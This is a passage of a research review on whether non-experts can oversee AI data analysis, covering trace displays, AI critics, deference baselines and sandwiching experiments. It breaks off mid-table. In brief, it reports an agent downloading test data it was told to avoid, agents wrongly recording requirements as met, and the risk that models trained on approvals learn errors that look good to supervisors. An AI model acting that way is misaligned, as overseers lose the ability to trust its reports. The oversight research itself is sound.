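Ticks on a checklist can also be verdicts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied ways to present the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent's ordinary record, or trace, lists each action with an explanation and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

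The first study used the ordinary trace. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it guessed. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive.

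The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A cited summary linked phrases in a short text to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks next to those the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The specification also took longest to review. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart seemed to encourage this because it showed a sensible plan without showing how well the agent had carried it out.

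The third study compared the ordinary trace with an improved specification linked to the trace. Each participant judged four finished tasks with each display, and two of the four answers were wrong. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

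The catch rate apparently did not change. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. But their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. With only 12 participants, the changes in speed and confidence are both uncertain.

The ticks may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

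A reviewer needs ordinary knowledge and some persistence to use such a display well. Someone who knows that the aquarium charges local residents less can question the agent's assumption that the family lives elsewhere. But participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which a manager reviewing a statistical model can rarely do.

### The layout of the reasoning

People's preferences are a poor guide to which layout helps them check an AI's work. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people, recruited through university classes, GPT-5's worked solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in six layouts. Some solutions contained a planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and participants had to choose the step where it occurred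 or say there was none.

| Layout | Overall favourite | False alarm rate | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with the level of agreement among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
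| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most often preferred the layout with a plan, but located only 57% of the errors in it. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best layout for locating errors, but it had the highest false alarm rate. Plain step-by-step reasoning had the highest share of errors located and the lowest false alarm rate. Lim and colleagues do not report a separate catch rate in their main results, so it is unclear how often participants noticed that something was wrong but chose the wrong step.

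The exact ranking is uncertain. Each layout received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty solutions, so a few different answers could change the order. The factual problems had planted errors in only two of the layouts, which makes some comparisons unfair. Participants could also compare the six versions of the same problem, an advantage that ordinary reviewers don't have.

The tasks were also short, averaging about four steps, and most adults could follow them. But a non-programmer reading an account of a regression may find every step equally obscure. In Virk and Liu's study, headings and alternatives helped marketers somewhat, but the marketers still struggled to reason through the AI's work.

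### AI critics

With all these displays, the reviewer still has to look for the error. An AI critic can take over part of the search. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), an interview study of 18 data visualisation practitioners, three said they already asked the same model or a different one to check the output or run tests, while eight relied on looking for visible errors.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic on a much longer piece of work. The AI system of the same name carries out research projects over many rounds and saves a record of its queries, results and code changes. A separate audit agent can search this record and answer a reviewer's questions about it.

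Eight machine-learning researchers reviewed an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models had suggested 75 ways to misrepresent the results. The experimenters removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those almost impossible to find in the time available, which left 36 planted errors. Four reviewers had an hour with the paper and its code, but no AI tools. The other four also had the audit agent and the saved record.

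| | Paper and code | With audit agent and record |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper's main result is that reviewers found 14 times as many errors with the audit agent, but this ratio depends on a comparison group that found only one error in total. The difference is still large for such a small study. But even with the audit agent, expert reviewers missed about 90% of the planted errors. The problems that matched no planted error may be real, since an AI-written paper may well contain errors that nobody planted.

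The comparison also changes two things at once, because one group had an AI assistant and a detailed record and the other had neither. An ordinary chatbot with access to the code might have helped nearly as much.

A separate test without human reviewers shows that the record helps the auditor. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify 25 altered claims in a list of 50. Its F1 score was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with only the report. This task was easier than the reviewers', because the claims were already listed. Auditors did less well with the records of other AI systems. In one such record, the evidence was scattered across several experiments, and every auditor missed the removal of a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model.

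These planted errors all misrepresented what the code or record showed, so an auditor could find them by comparison. A bad method that the report describes accurately is harder to find. Audits of DiscoveryAgent's own work did find some natural errors of this kind. In one project, the system had downloaded test data that it was supposed to avoid. In another, it had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters.

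The study can't show how well non-experts would do with a critic. One reviewer challenged the audit agent's objection to a statistic by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the objection. Someone without training in statistics might well have accepted the objection. With a critic, reviewers have less need to find faults themselves, but they still have to ask useful questions and recognise bad objections.

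### Matching the help to the cause

The best help depends on why the reviewer would miss the error. The table adds a fourth, practical cause to the three discussed earlier, which is that the evidence may be available but hard to find in a long record.

| Why the reviewer misses the error | Help to try first | What the reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| They have no evidence that could reveal it | Links from each figure to its filters, rows and intermediate results | An idea of what the figure should cover |
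| They have the knowledge but don't apply it | A short list of assumptions to question, or a choice between small outputs | Willingness to consider each one |
| They lack the knowledge | A critic that explains the fault and shows evidence, or a more skilled reviewer | Some way to tell a good objection from a bad one |
| The evidence is buried in a long record | A critic that searches the record and points to the relevant place | Time to look at what it found |

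A link from each figure to the steps behind it would probably help with the returned-items analysis, because it would show that the assistant added up units across two orders. A marketer who forgets about holidays needs a prompt, such as a note that the model uses only the variables in the table. Neither would help a manager much with label leakage. Even if every figure linked correctly to its steps, the manager might not know that those steps make the accuracy meaningless. A critic could explain the problem, but if the decision is important, a data scientist should look at it too.

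These recommendations are partly inference, because Jain and colleagues' lay raters checked sentences rather than real analytical work, and the DiscoveryAgent reviewers, who did examine such work, were experts.

### When the helper makes the same mistake

An AI helper may repeat the error it is supposed to help the reviewer find. If a critic also takes "items" to mean units, it will confirm that customers returned 5 items. A reviewer who sees only this verdict has more reason to accept the answer, because two AI systems now agree on it. If the reviewer can also see the two filtered rows, they may still notice that the rows contain only two products.

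A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors unaided. A critic's verdict raises this to 80% for errors that the critic detects, but lowers it to 20% for errors that it shares. If it shares a fraction *s* of all the errors, the reviewers' overall catch rate is

0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2*s* = 0.8 − 0.6*s*

The critic helps if *s*, the fraction of errors it shares, is below two-thirds, and does harm above that. If showing evidence without a verdict raises the catch rate to 55% for the errors the critic detects and leaves it at 40% for the others, the overall rate is 0.55 − 0.15*s*. Evidence alone is then the better choice when *s* is above about 0.56, and in this example it is never worse than no help.

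Experiments with planted errors can easily underestimate *s*. Experimenters usually add these errors to the model's finished work, so a critic based on the same model may have no particular tendency to overlook them. With a natural error, whatever led the model to misread the request may also mislead the critic. Using a different model as the critic may reduce this overlap without removing it.

Experimenters can estimate *s* by running the critic on natural errors before any reviewer sees its output. They can then report reviewers' catch rates separately for the errors the critic found and those it missed. To measure false alarms, they also need to include correct analyses that the critic wrongly criticises.

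## Scoring the reviewer against simple deference

Overall accuracy, the share of analyses on which the reviewer makes the right decision, is a poor measure of oversight when the model is usually right, because anyone can score well by accepting everything. The score from accepting everything is called the deference baseline, and a reviewer who catches real errors can easily fall below it.

### How catching errors can lower the score

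Suppose an AI system produces 100 analyses and 90 are correct. One reviewer accepts them all. Another checks each one, catches 4 of the 10 incorrect analyses, and wrongly rejects 9 correct ones.

| | Accepts everything | Checks each analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Good analyses accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Good analyses rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong analyses rejected | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong analyses accepted | 10 | 6 |
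| Overall accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 10% |

The reviewer who checks has the lower score but lets four fewer errors through, at the price of nine false alarms. If a missed error costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, accepting everything costs 10*M* and checking costs 6*M* + 9*F*. Checking is better only if 4*M* is more than 9*F*, so a missed error has to cost more than 2.25 times as much as a false alarm. A false alarm might waste an hour of a data scientist's time, while a wrong pricing analysis might lose a company a month's profit, so checking would often be worthwhile. For a chart in a staff newsletter, it probably wouldn't be. (The calculation leaves out the reviewer's own time.)

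More generally, let *w* be the share of analyses that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The reviewer's overall accuracy is

(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wc*

and the deference baseline is 1 − *w*. The reviewer beats the baseline only if *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*f*. When a tenth of the analyses are wrong, this requires a catch rate more than nine times the false alarm rate. The break-even cost ratio, which is 2.25 in the example, is (1 − *w*)*f* / (*wc*).

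Overall accuracy, and whether it beats deference, therefore depends heavily on the share of wrong analyses the experimenter includes. In a study by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers judging AI-written assertions caught 49% of the wrong ones and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Half of the assertions were wrong, so the programmers' accuracy was about 62%, compared with 50% for accepting every assertion. If only a tenth had been wrong and the programmers had kept the same two rates, they would have scored about 72%, below the 90% from accepting them all.

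### Opportunity and risk

Many experiments ask people for their own answer instead of a decision to accept or reject. Shi and colleagues define a set of measures for this case:

- Human accuracy when the model is wrong is the share of the model's errors on which the person gives the right answer.
- Human accuracy when the model is right is the share of its correct answers on which the person is also right.
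- The opportunity is the share of all items on which the person is right and the model is wrong.
- The risk is the share of all items on which the person is wrong and the model is right.

If a reviewer only accepts or rejects the model's answer, their accuracy is the catch rate when the model is wrong and 100% minus the false alarm rate when it is right. A reviewer who has to supply an answer can replace the model's wrong number with another wrong number, so their accuracy when the model is wrong may be lower than the catch rate.

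Opportunity and risk are both fractions of all the items, so the reviewer's accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus the opportunity minus the risk. In the example, the opportunity is 4% and the risk is 9%, so the reviewer's accuracy is 90 + 4 − 9 = 85%. Someone who always knew whether to trust the reviewer or the model would get 94 analyses right. In general, perfect selection improves on the more accurate of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. A reviewer who makes exactly the same mistakes as the model offers no opportunity, however accurate both are.

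### An early success

Participants beat the deference baseline in the trial that established sandwiching experiments with language models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than today's models, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. One set, MMLU, contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other, QuALITY, tests understanding of long stories, which participants had too little time to read in full.

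Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each task who scored far above the others when working alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. Keeping these two would have undermined the skill gap between participants and the model that the design needs, but removing them leaves only four people per task.

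| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, individual average | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, individual average | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

By the gap formula, the assistant closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Simply deferring to the answers the model gave under its best prompting method would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. The improvement beyond deference is still large, although the expert figures are rough. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would perform, and the QuALITY figure comes from people with no time limit.

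The participants' confidence was less encouraging. With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. When the four people's combined vote on an MMLU question had 99% confidence, the maximum allowed, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them, and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

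### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person can beat both the model and their own unaided score without evaluating any of the model's work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 40 plus a quarter of 60, which is 55. A model that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question scores 60. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model's answers to the other 60, they score 40 + 36 = 76.

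These invented numbers are close to the MMLU results. The person corrected 16 of the model's 40 errors, a 40% catch rate, with no false alarms. All 16 corrections were on questions the person could already answer, so even the catch rate makes the oversight look more effective than it is. They caught no errors on the other 60 questions, the only ones that resemble the oversight problem. If a better model knew everything this person knows, the person's advantage would disappear.

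Recchia and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened in the 2022 trial, and reanalysed its transcripts. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent none, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the odds fell by 15% per message in an unpublished repeat of the trial with a stronger model. If the gains had come from cross-examining the assistant, we might expect longer conversations to have led to more correct answers.

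This evidence is suggestive at best. People probably talk longer about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway, so the pattern could appear even if cross-examination is useful. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the gain.

Simple deference explains little of the improvement from 49% to 77% on QuALITY. Correct and incorrect answers both followed an average of 4.5 messages. Participants had not read the stories, so they had few answers of their own to rely on, but they did have the text. Several asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the story, and one searched for unusual words that the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun". The improvement is therefore better evidence for oversight than the MMLU result, at least where people can check the model's claims against a source they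 can read. In a data analysis, a reviewer who knows what the rows should contain might be able to use intermediate tables in a similar way.

### When people cannot fall back on their own knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew anything about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Every question had two options. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right exactly 75% of the time, which set the deference baseline.

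In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two arguments that a model had written, one for each option. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Participants without the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-3.5. Those with the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from either GPT-3.5 or the other group. On average, participants would have done at least as well by copying GPT-3.5's first answer.

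Recchia and colleagues report that each participant saw one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and that participants got it right in 72 of these 192 cases, a catch rate of about 38%. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must also have overruled about 18% of the model's correct answers. At these rates, a reviewer would be more useful than simple deference if a missed error were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. The conclusion that people did worse than the model holds only if both mistakes are about equally harmful.

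Twenty of the 72 were not real catches, because GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation and the person only had to agree. In 40, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. A model that is consistently wrong, or deliberately deceptive, would give reviewers fewer contradictions to find.

The opposing arguments also helped more than the overall scores suggest, and a researcher who looked only at those scores would have dismissed a promising form of help. In an exploratory analysis, people who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001), with no matching loss on the others. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so if accuracy on the rest was the same in both groups, the four-point difference in overall accuracy corresponds to about 16 points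 on the model's errors.

Scoring people's confidence can also reward deference. The researchers calculated Brier scores, which measure how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. People who did not see the opposing arguments scored 0.33, compared with 0.38 for those who did. They were more confident in the model, which was usually right.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

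The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and recorded their estimates again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave their final estimates. They knew that the model was usually right. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

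The suggested questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time. Experts who examined the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Both groups again scored slightly below the deference baseline.

Most worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the increase for wrong answers. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

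People can reasonably trust an answer a little more after looking for problems and finding none. But research sometimes exposes an error, so people who weigh evidence well should on average become less confident in false answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues attribute the opposite result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants often treated the absence of a clear contradiction as support. When GPT-4's reasoning contained several true statements and one false one, confirming the true ones may have made the whole answer look sound. Similarly, a manager who checks that the totals in an AI analysis add up could wrongly conclude that the rest of the analysis is correct.

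Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. Recchia and colleagues report that this group also averaged 73%, but with far more varied scores. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. If most people mostly deferred to GPT-4, we would expect their scores to cluster closely around 75%. The comparison is weak because these ten people were not part of the random assignment, but it shows how two groups may have reached the same average accuracy in quite different ways.

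### Help that reduced useful corrections

In the largest recent study of this problem, from October 2026, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets covering factual questions, cultural knowledge, reasoning, bias, choices between two AI replies, unsafe plans for household robots, and deception or sabotage by AI systems. None of the datasets involves reviewing a data analysis, so the results apply here only by analogy.

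Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short rationale. The other used Gemini 3 Flash to divide the question into smaller ones and answer those it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers, and they answered the remaining questions themselves.

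All the figures in the table are from the paper or follow directly from its figures. Each form of help has its own comparison because the two models were wrong on different items.

| Percentage | No help (compared with Sonnet) | Candidate answers from Sonnet | No help (compared with Gemini) | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference baseline | 65.3 | 65.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Group accuracy | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
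| Accuracy when the model is wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| Accuracy when the model is right | 76 | 84 | 78 | 89 |
| Opportunity | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Risk | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |

Groups with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors but also overruled fewer of its correct answers, so overall accuracy barely changed. Groups that used Gemini's smaller questions did better than both unaided groups and Gemini, a modest success by the usual standard. But for every 100 items, they left about five more of the model's errors uncorrected than unaided groups did, and replaced about seven fewer right answers with wrong ones. Unaided groups would be the better choice if leaving an error uncorrected did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as overruling a correct answer.

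The loss matters most where an error is dangerous. Unaided groups were right about detailed but unsafe plans for household robots 89.7% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, while accuracy on the safe plans rose.

Showing alternatives did little to stop people from following the model. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception, and 16% of the time when choosing between AI replies. They could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its explanations may have persuaded them. Gemini's smaller questions also left people less to do than intended. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

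These comparisons between conditions don't establish that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also used a separate run to judge whether each model was wrong, so the advice that raters saw could differ from the answer in the comparison. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web in that run but not when helping raters. One of these was a set of factual questions, on which accuracy fell by 26 points when raters saw the candidate answers. Help from a model without web access probably explains part of that fall.

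The results also varied a lot between tasks. On questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Better ways of combining people with models might recover some of the lost corrections, but Shi and colleagues had little success with rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

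An earlier project by some of the same researchers found less damage. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Help therefore doesn't always reduce useful corrections, but a higher overall score isn't evidence that it has increased them.

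### The wider record

These results fit a broader pattern in research on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 in a meta-analysis, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it beat both when the people were better.

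A non-expert who has to accept or reject an analysis from a more capable model is in the least favourable position on both counts. But averages over so many kinds of task and system are a weak guide to any particular case, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 taken alone showed no overall effect in either direction. In at least one data-work experiment, by contrast, individual students using APEL's small tables chose correct database queries more often than they would have by accepting Codex's first choice.

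### What a data-analysis study should report

Four counts for each condition are enough to calculate most of the measures above: how many right analyses reviewers accepted and rejected, and how many wrong ones. A useful report would add the following:

- The deference baseline for the same analyses, scored with the same answer key.
- How well the reviewers do the same kind of task without seeing the AI's work. Catches on problems they could solve themselves should appear separately, because they may disappear when the model improves.
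- What counted as a catch, and in particular whether reviewers had to name the error.
- Reviewers' confidence before and after checking, with right and wrong analyses kept apart. A check that raises confidence equally in both is doing harm.
- The time that reviewers took, and the cost ratio at which their checking would be worthwhile.
- How the researchers assigned people to conditions, how many judgements each analysis received, and how many answers they discarded.

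Mistakes in the last of these can distort a result. Shi and colleagues found that, on one dataset, older data had given their unaided groups about seven votes per item, while the groups with help had about three. Larger groups tend to vote more accurately, so the extra votes exaggerated how well people did without help. On another dataset, their software had silently discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from people who worked through the smaller questions. That fault accounted for most of the apparent benefit of using the smaller questions.

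A study also needs enough wrong analyses. A reviewer who catches 4 errors out of 10 might have a true catch rate between about 12% and 74%. With 40 caught out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. But if only a tenth of the analyses are wrong, collecting 100 errors takes 1,000 analyses. Experimenters can save effort by including more errors than reviewers would meet at work, then using the formula to calculate accuracy for a realistic mix. That calculation assumes reviewers behave the same way when errors are rare. People who find a mistake in every second analysis may well stay more suspicious than people who find one in every tenth, so at least one group should see errors at the rate of ordinary use.

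## Which data-analysis studies are sandwiching experiments

None of the six studies in the table below meets all six criteria for a sandwiching experiment. APEL, in which non-programmers choose between outputs on small tables, comes closest. "Not shown" means the study did not measure what the criterion requires.

| Study | Reviewer can't do the task reliably | Model has more skill | Result can be scored | No expert help | Procedure to improve output or labels | Measures share of gap closed |
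|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | Yes | Not shown | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Partly | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Wiles and colleagues | Partly | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Zhong and colleagues (APEL) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Law and colleagues | Partly | Not shown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Queen and colleagues (DiscoveryAgent audit) | Partly | Not shown | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

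### The doubtful cells

Several studies used reviewers who already had some of the relevant skill. The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' trial included competent coders, and about a third of Law and colleagues' participants called themselves advanced or expert data analysts. Gu and colleagues studied professional analysts and concluded that understanding an AI's work often requires knowledge and experience of data analysis.

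The machine-learning researchers who reviewed DiscoveryAgent's paper are harder to classify. They are experts by training, yet those without the audit agent found an average of only 0.25 planted errors in an hour. Bowman and colleagues used a time limit to turn capable readers into non-experts, and the hour may have had the same effect here. But experts in a hurry still have the knowledge to judge whether a critic's objection makes sense, which is where a real non-expert is most likely to fail.

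Only APEL's researchers scored the model alone on the same tasks and by the same standard as the people using it. Virk and Liu never had the marketers, the model and a data scientist do the same work, so they did not measure a skill gap. The audit agent in Queen and colleagues' study did very well on a separate list of altered claims, but nobody tested it alone on the 36 errors the human reviewers were looking for. It might have found more than the 3.5 errors that reviewers using it found on average, in which case it would have done better without them.

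The scoring is doubtful in two studies. No independent expert checked Virk and Liu's list of flaws. In the DiscoveryAgent study, reporting a real problem earned no credit unless it matched a planted error. The matching was consistent, though. A language model did it five times, and its decisions agreed on 53 of 54 reported problems.

Expert knowledge can also enter a trial through the material that reviewers see. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, the researchers knew which statements were wrong and showed reviewers the errors in red. This is the clearest breach of the rule against expert help. Virk and Liu corrected the AI's explanations and edited the alternatives for clarity, which is a milder problem because their edits did not point to the flaws.

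Three studies are rated "partly" for their procedure. Virk and Liu added a procedure only in their second survey. Gu and colleagues gave every analyst the same interface, so they had no comparison group without it. Wiles and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT but no specific method for checking its output.

Few studies measure the remaining gap. Wiles and colleagues compared consultants with data scientists who worked without AI, but a sandwiching experiment calls for a comparison with experts supervising the model. The DiscoveryAgent study has no expert ceiling. If a perfect score of 36 is used instead, the audit agent closed (3.50 − 0.25) / (36 − 0.25), or about 9%, of the gap.

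### What each study can contribute

Virk and Liu's first survey is best seen as the unaided arm of an unfinished sandwiching experiment. It has the kind of participants such an experiment needs, and their second survey is a small pilot of possible ways to help them. Gu and colleagues describe how analysts check their work, which is useful for designing that help, but they don't report how often the checks succeed.

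Wiles and colleagues' trial arguably counts as a sandwiching experiment. The designers chose tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong by itself, so anyone who reached a fully correct answer must have corrected it somewhere. But the coding score gave credit for each completed step, so a consultant could have earned much of it by copying ChatGPT's code. Without a score for ChatGPT alone on the same steps, we can't separate correction from copying. The trial is evidence about oversight only where people had to find or repair the model's mistakes.

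APEL has a stronger claim to be a sandwiching experiment because its students labeled programs they could not read, and their labels were scored against a corrected answer key. Its results also allow a rough version of the gap calculation. The two researchers who wrote the key did so by answering APEL's questions themselves, so expert supervision through APEL could have reached at most 88%, the ceiling set by Codex's candidates. If non-programmers without APEL would have accepted Codex's first choice, the students' pooled answers closed at least (75 − 59) / (88 − 59), or 55%, of the gap. That assumption is untested because no group of students reviewed Codex's queries without the small tables.

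The most serious of three objections to counting APEL as a sandwiching experiment is that experts contributed. Each prompt to Codex included eight example questions about the same database with expert-written queries, and Zhong and colleagues chose some of these examples for their similarity to the new question. The examples helped Codex's first choice too, so they don't explain why the students beat it. But they may have raised the highest accuracy the students could reach with Codex's candidates, and a company with no past queries might get worse candidates.

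Another objection is that the students could only choose among the model's candidates or reject them all; they could not repair one. This limits how far APEL can improve on the model, but selection is still supervision, and much of the human feedback used in training consists of choices between a model's outputs.

The last objection is that Codex is old. The 2021 model got 41% of the questions wrong, so students had many easy improvements to make. The experiment still had the right structure for its time, but its result is weak evidence about models whose errors are rarer and probably subtler.

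Bowman and colleagues count their trial as a relaxed sandwiching experiment, although they revealed the answers and left out the strongest participants. By that standard, APEL's trial should count too.

### The strict and loose definitions

Under the strict definition, non-experts must improve or train the model, and experts then score its performance. Bowman and colleagues describe the full protocol this way and acknowledge that their experiment "does not fully implement" it. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one commenter wanted experts and their data to be "completely and totally absent from the training process". Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have emphasised this more.

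No study in the table meets this definition. APEL comes closest again, because Zhong and colleagues describe how the students' answers could be used to retrain the model. They did not try it, and they list this as a limitation.

Under the loose definition, any scored judgement by a weaker supervisor counts as sandwiching. Another commenter on Cotra's post suggested simply testing whether people supervise better with a tool than without it. The main argument for this view is that training feedback consists of such judgements. A reviewer who accepts one analysis and rejects another produces two labels, and a procedure that makes those labels more accurate should improve training. Bowman and colleagues go further and argue that success with a fixed model is nearly as strong evidence as success in the full protocol.

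That seems too generous, because training changes which errors reviewers see. Suppose reviewers catch wrong analyses mainly when a number looks implausible. A model trained on their approvals might learn to avoid implausible numbers while making as many plausible mistakes as before. The reviewers' catch rate would then fall, though their skill hadn't changed, and a test on a fixed set of analyses can't detect this. The commenter who wanted experts kept out of training expected this kind of failure, in which training produces something that looks good to supervisors but isn't.

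The loose definition is enough for a manager deciding whether to accept one analysis, because that decision doesn't train a model. For claims about training, a good result on a fixed set is necessary but not sufficient. A bad result is also inconclusive, because using a fixed model rules out methods in which non-experts retrain it. Cotra treated what counts as sandwiching as a matter of degree. In her view, a project counts less the more obvious its training signal is, which would put database queries with known answers below open-ended forecasting.

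Recent papers use the word "sandwiching" even more loosely. Zhou and colleagues call their website-building study a sandwich protocol and assign all three roles, but a language model played most of the non-experts and another did most of the scoring. No expert supervised the model either, so a perfect match with the hidden requirements served as the upper bound. But they trained the questioning agent on user feedback, which is closer to the strict definition than anything in the table.

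*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sandwiching" most broadly. It lists weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a smaller model's imperfect labels train a larger one, as a method that researchers have assessed by sandwiching. It also includes evaluations that a language model writes in place of human labels. Neither needs a human reviewer, and the second doesn't need a weaker supervisor. A paper's use of the term therefore doesn't reliably show whether it tested what non-experts can do.

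### The missing experiment

A proper test would give every group the same analyses. Each analysis should answer a real manager's question by combining several tables, so that a non-expert couldn't easily redo it in a spreadsheet, and should produce a number or short table that experts can check. The model's errors should occur naturally. Two data scientists who know the purpose of each question would decide which analyses are correct, and the researchers would keep 40 correct and 40 wrong ones.

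Each person would judge five wrong and five correct analyses in random order, accepting or rejecting each and naming the fault in any they reject.

| Group | People | What they have |
|---|---|---|
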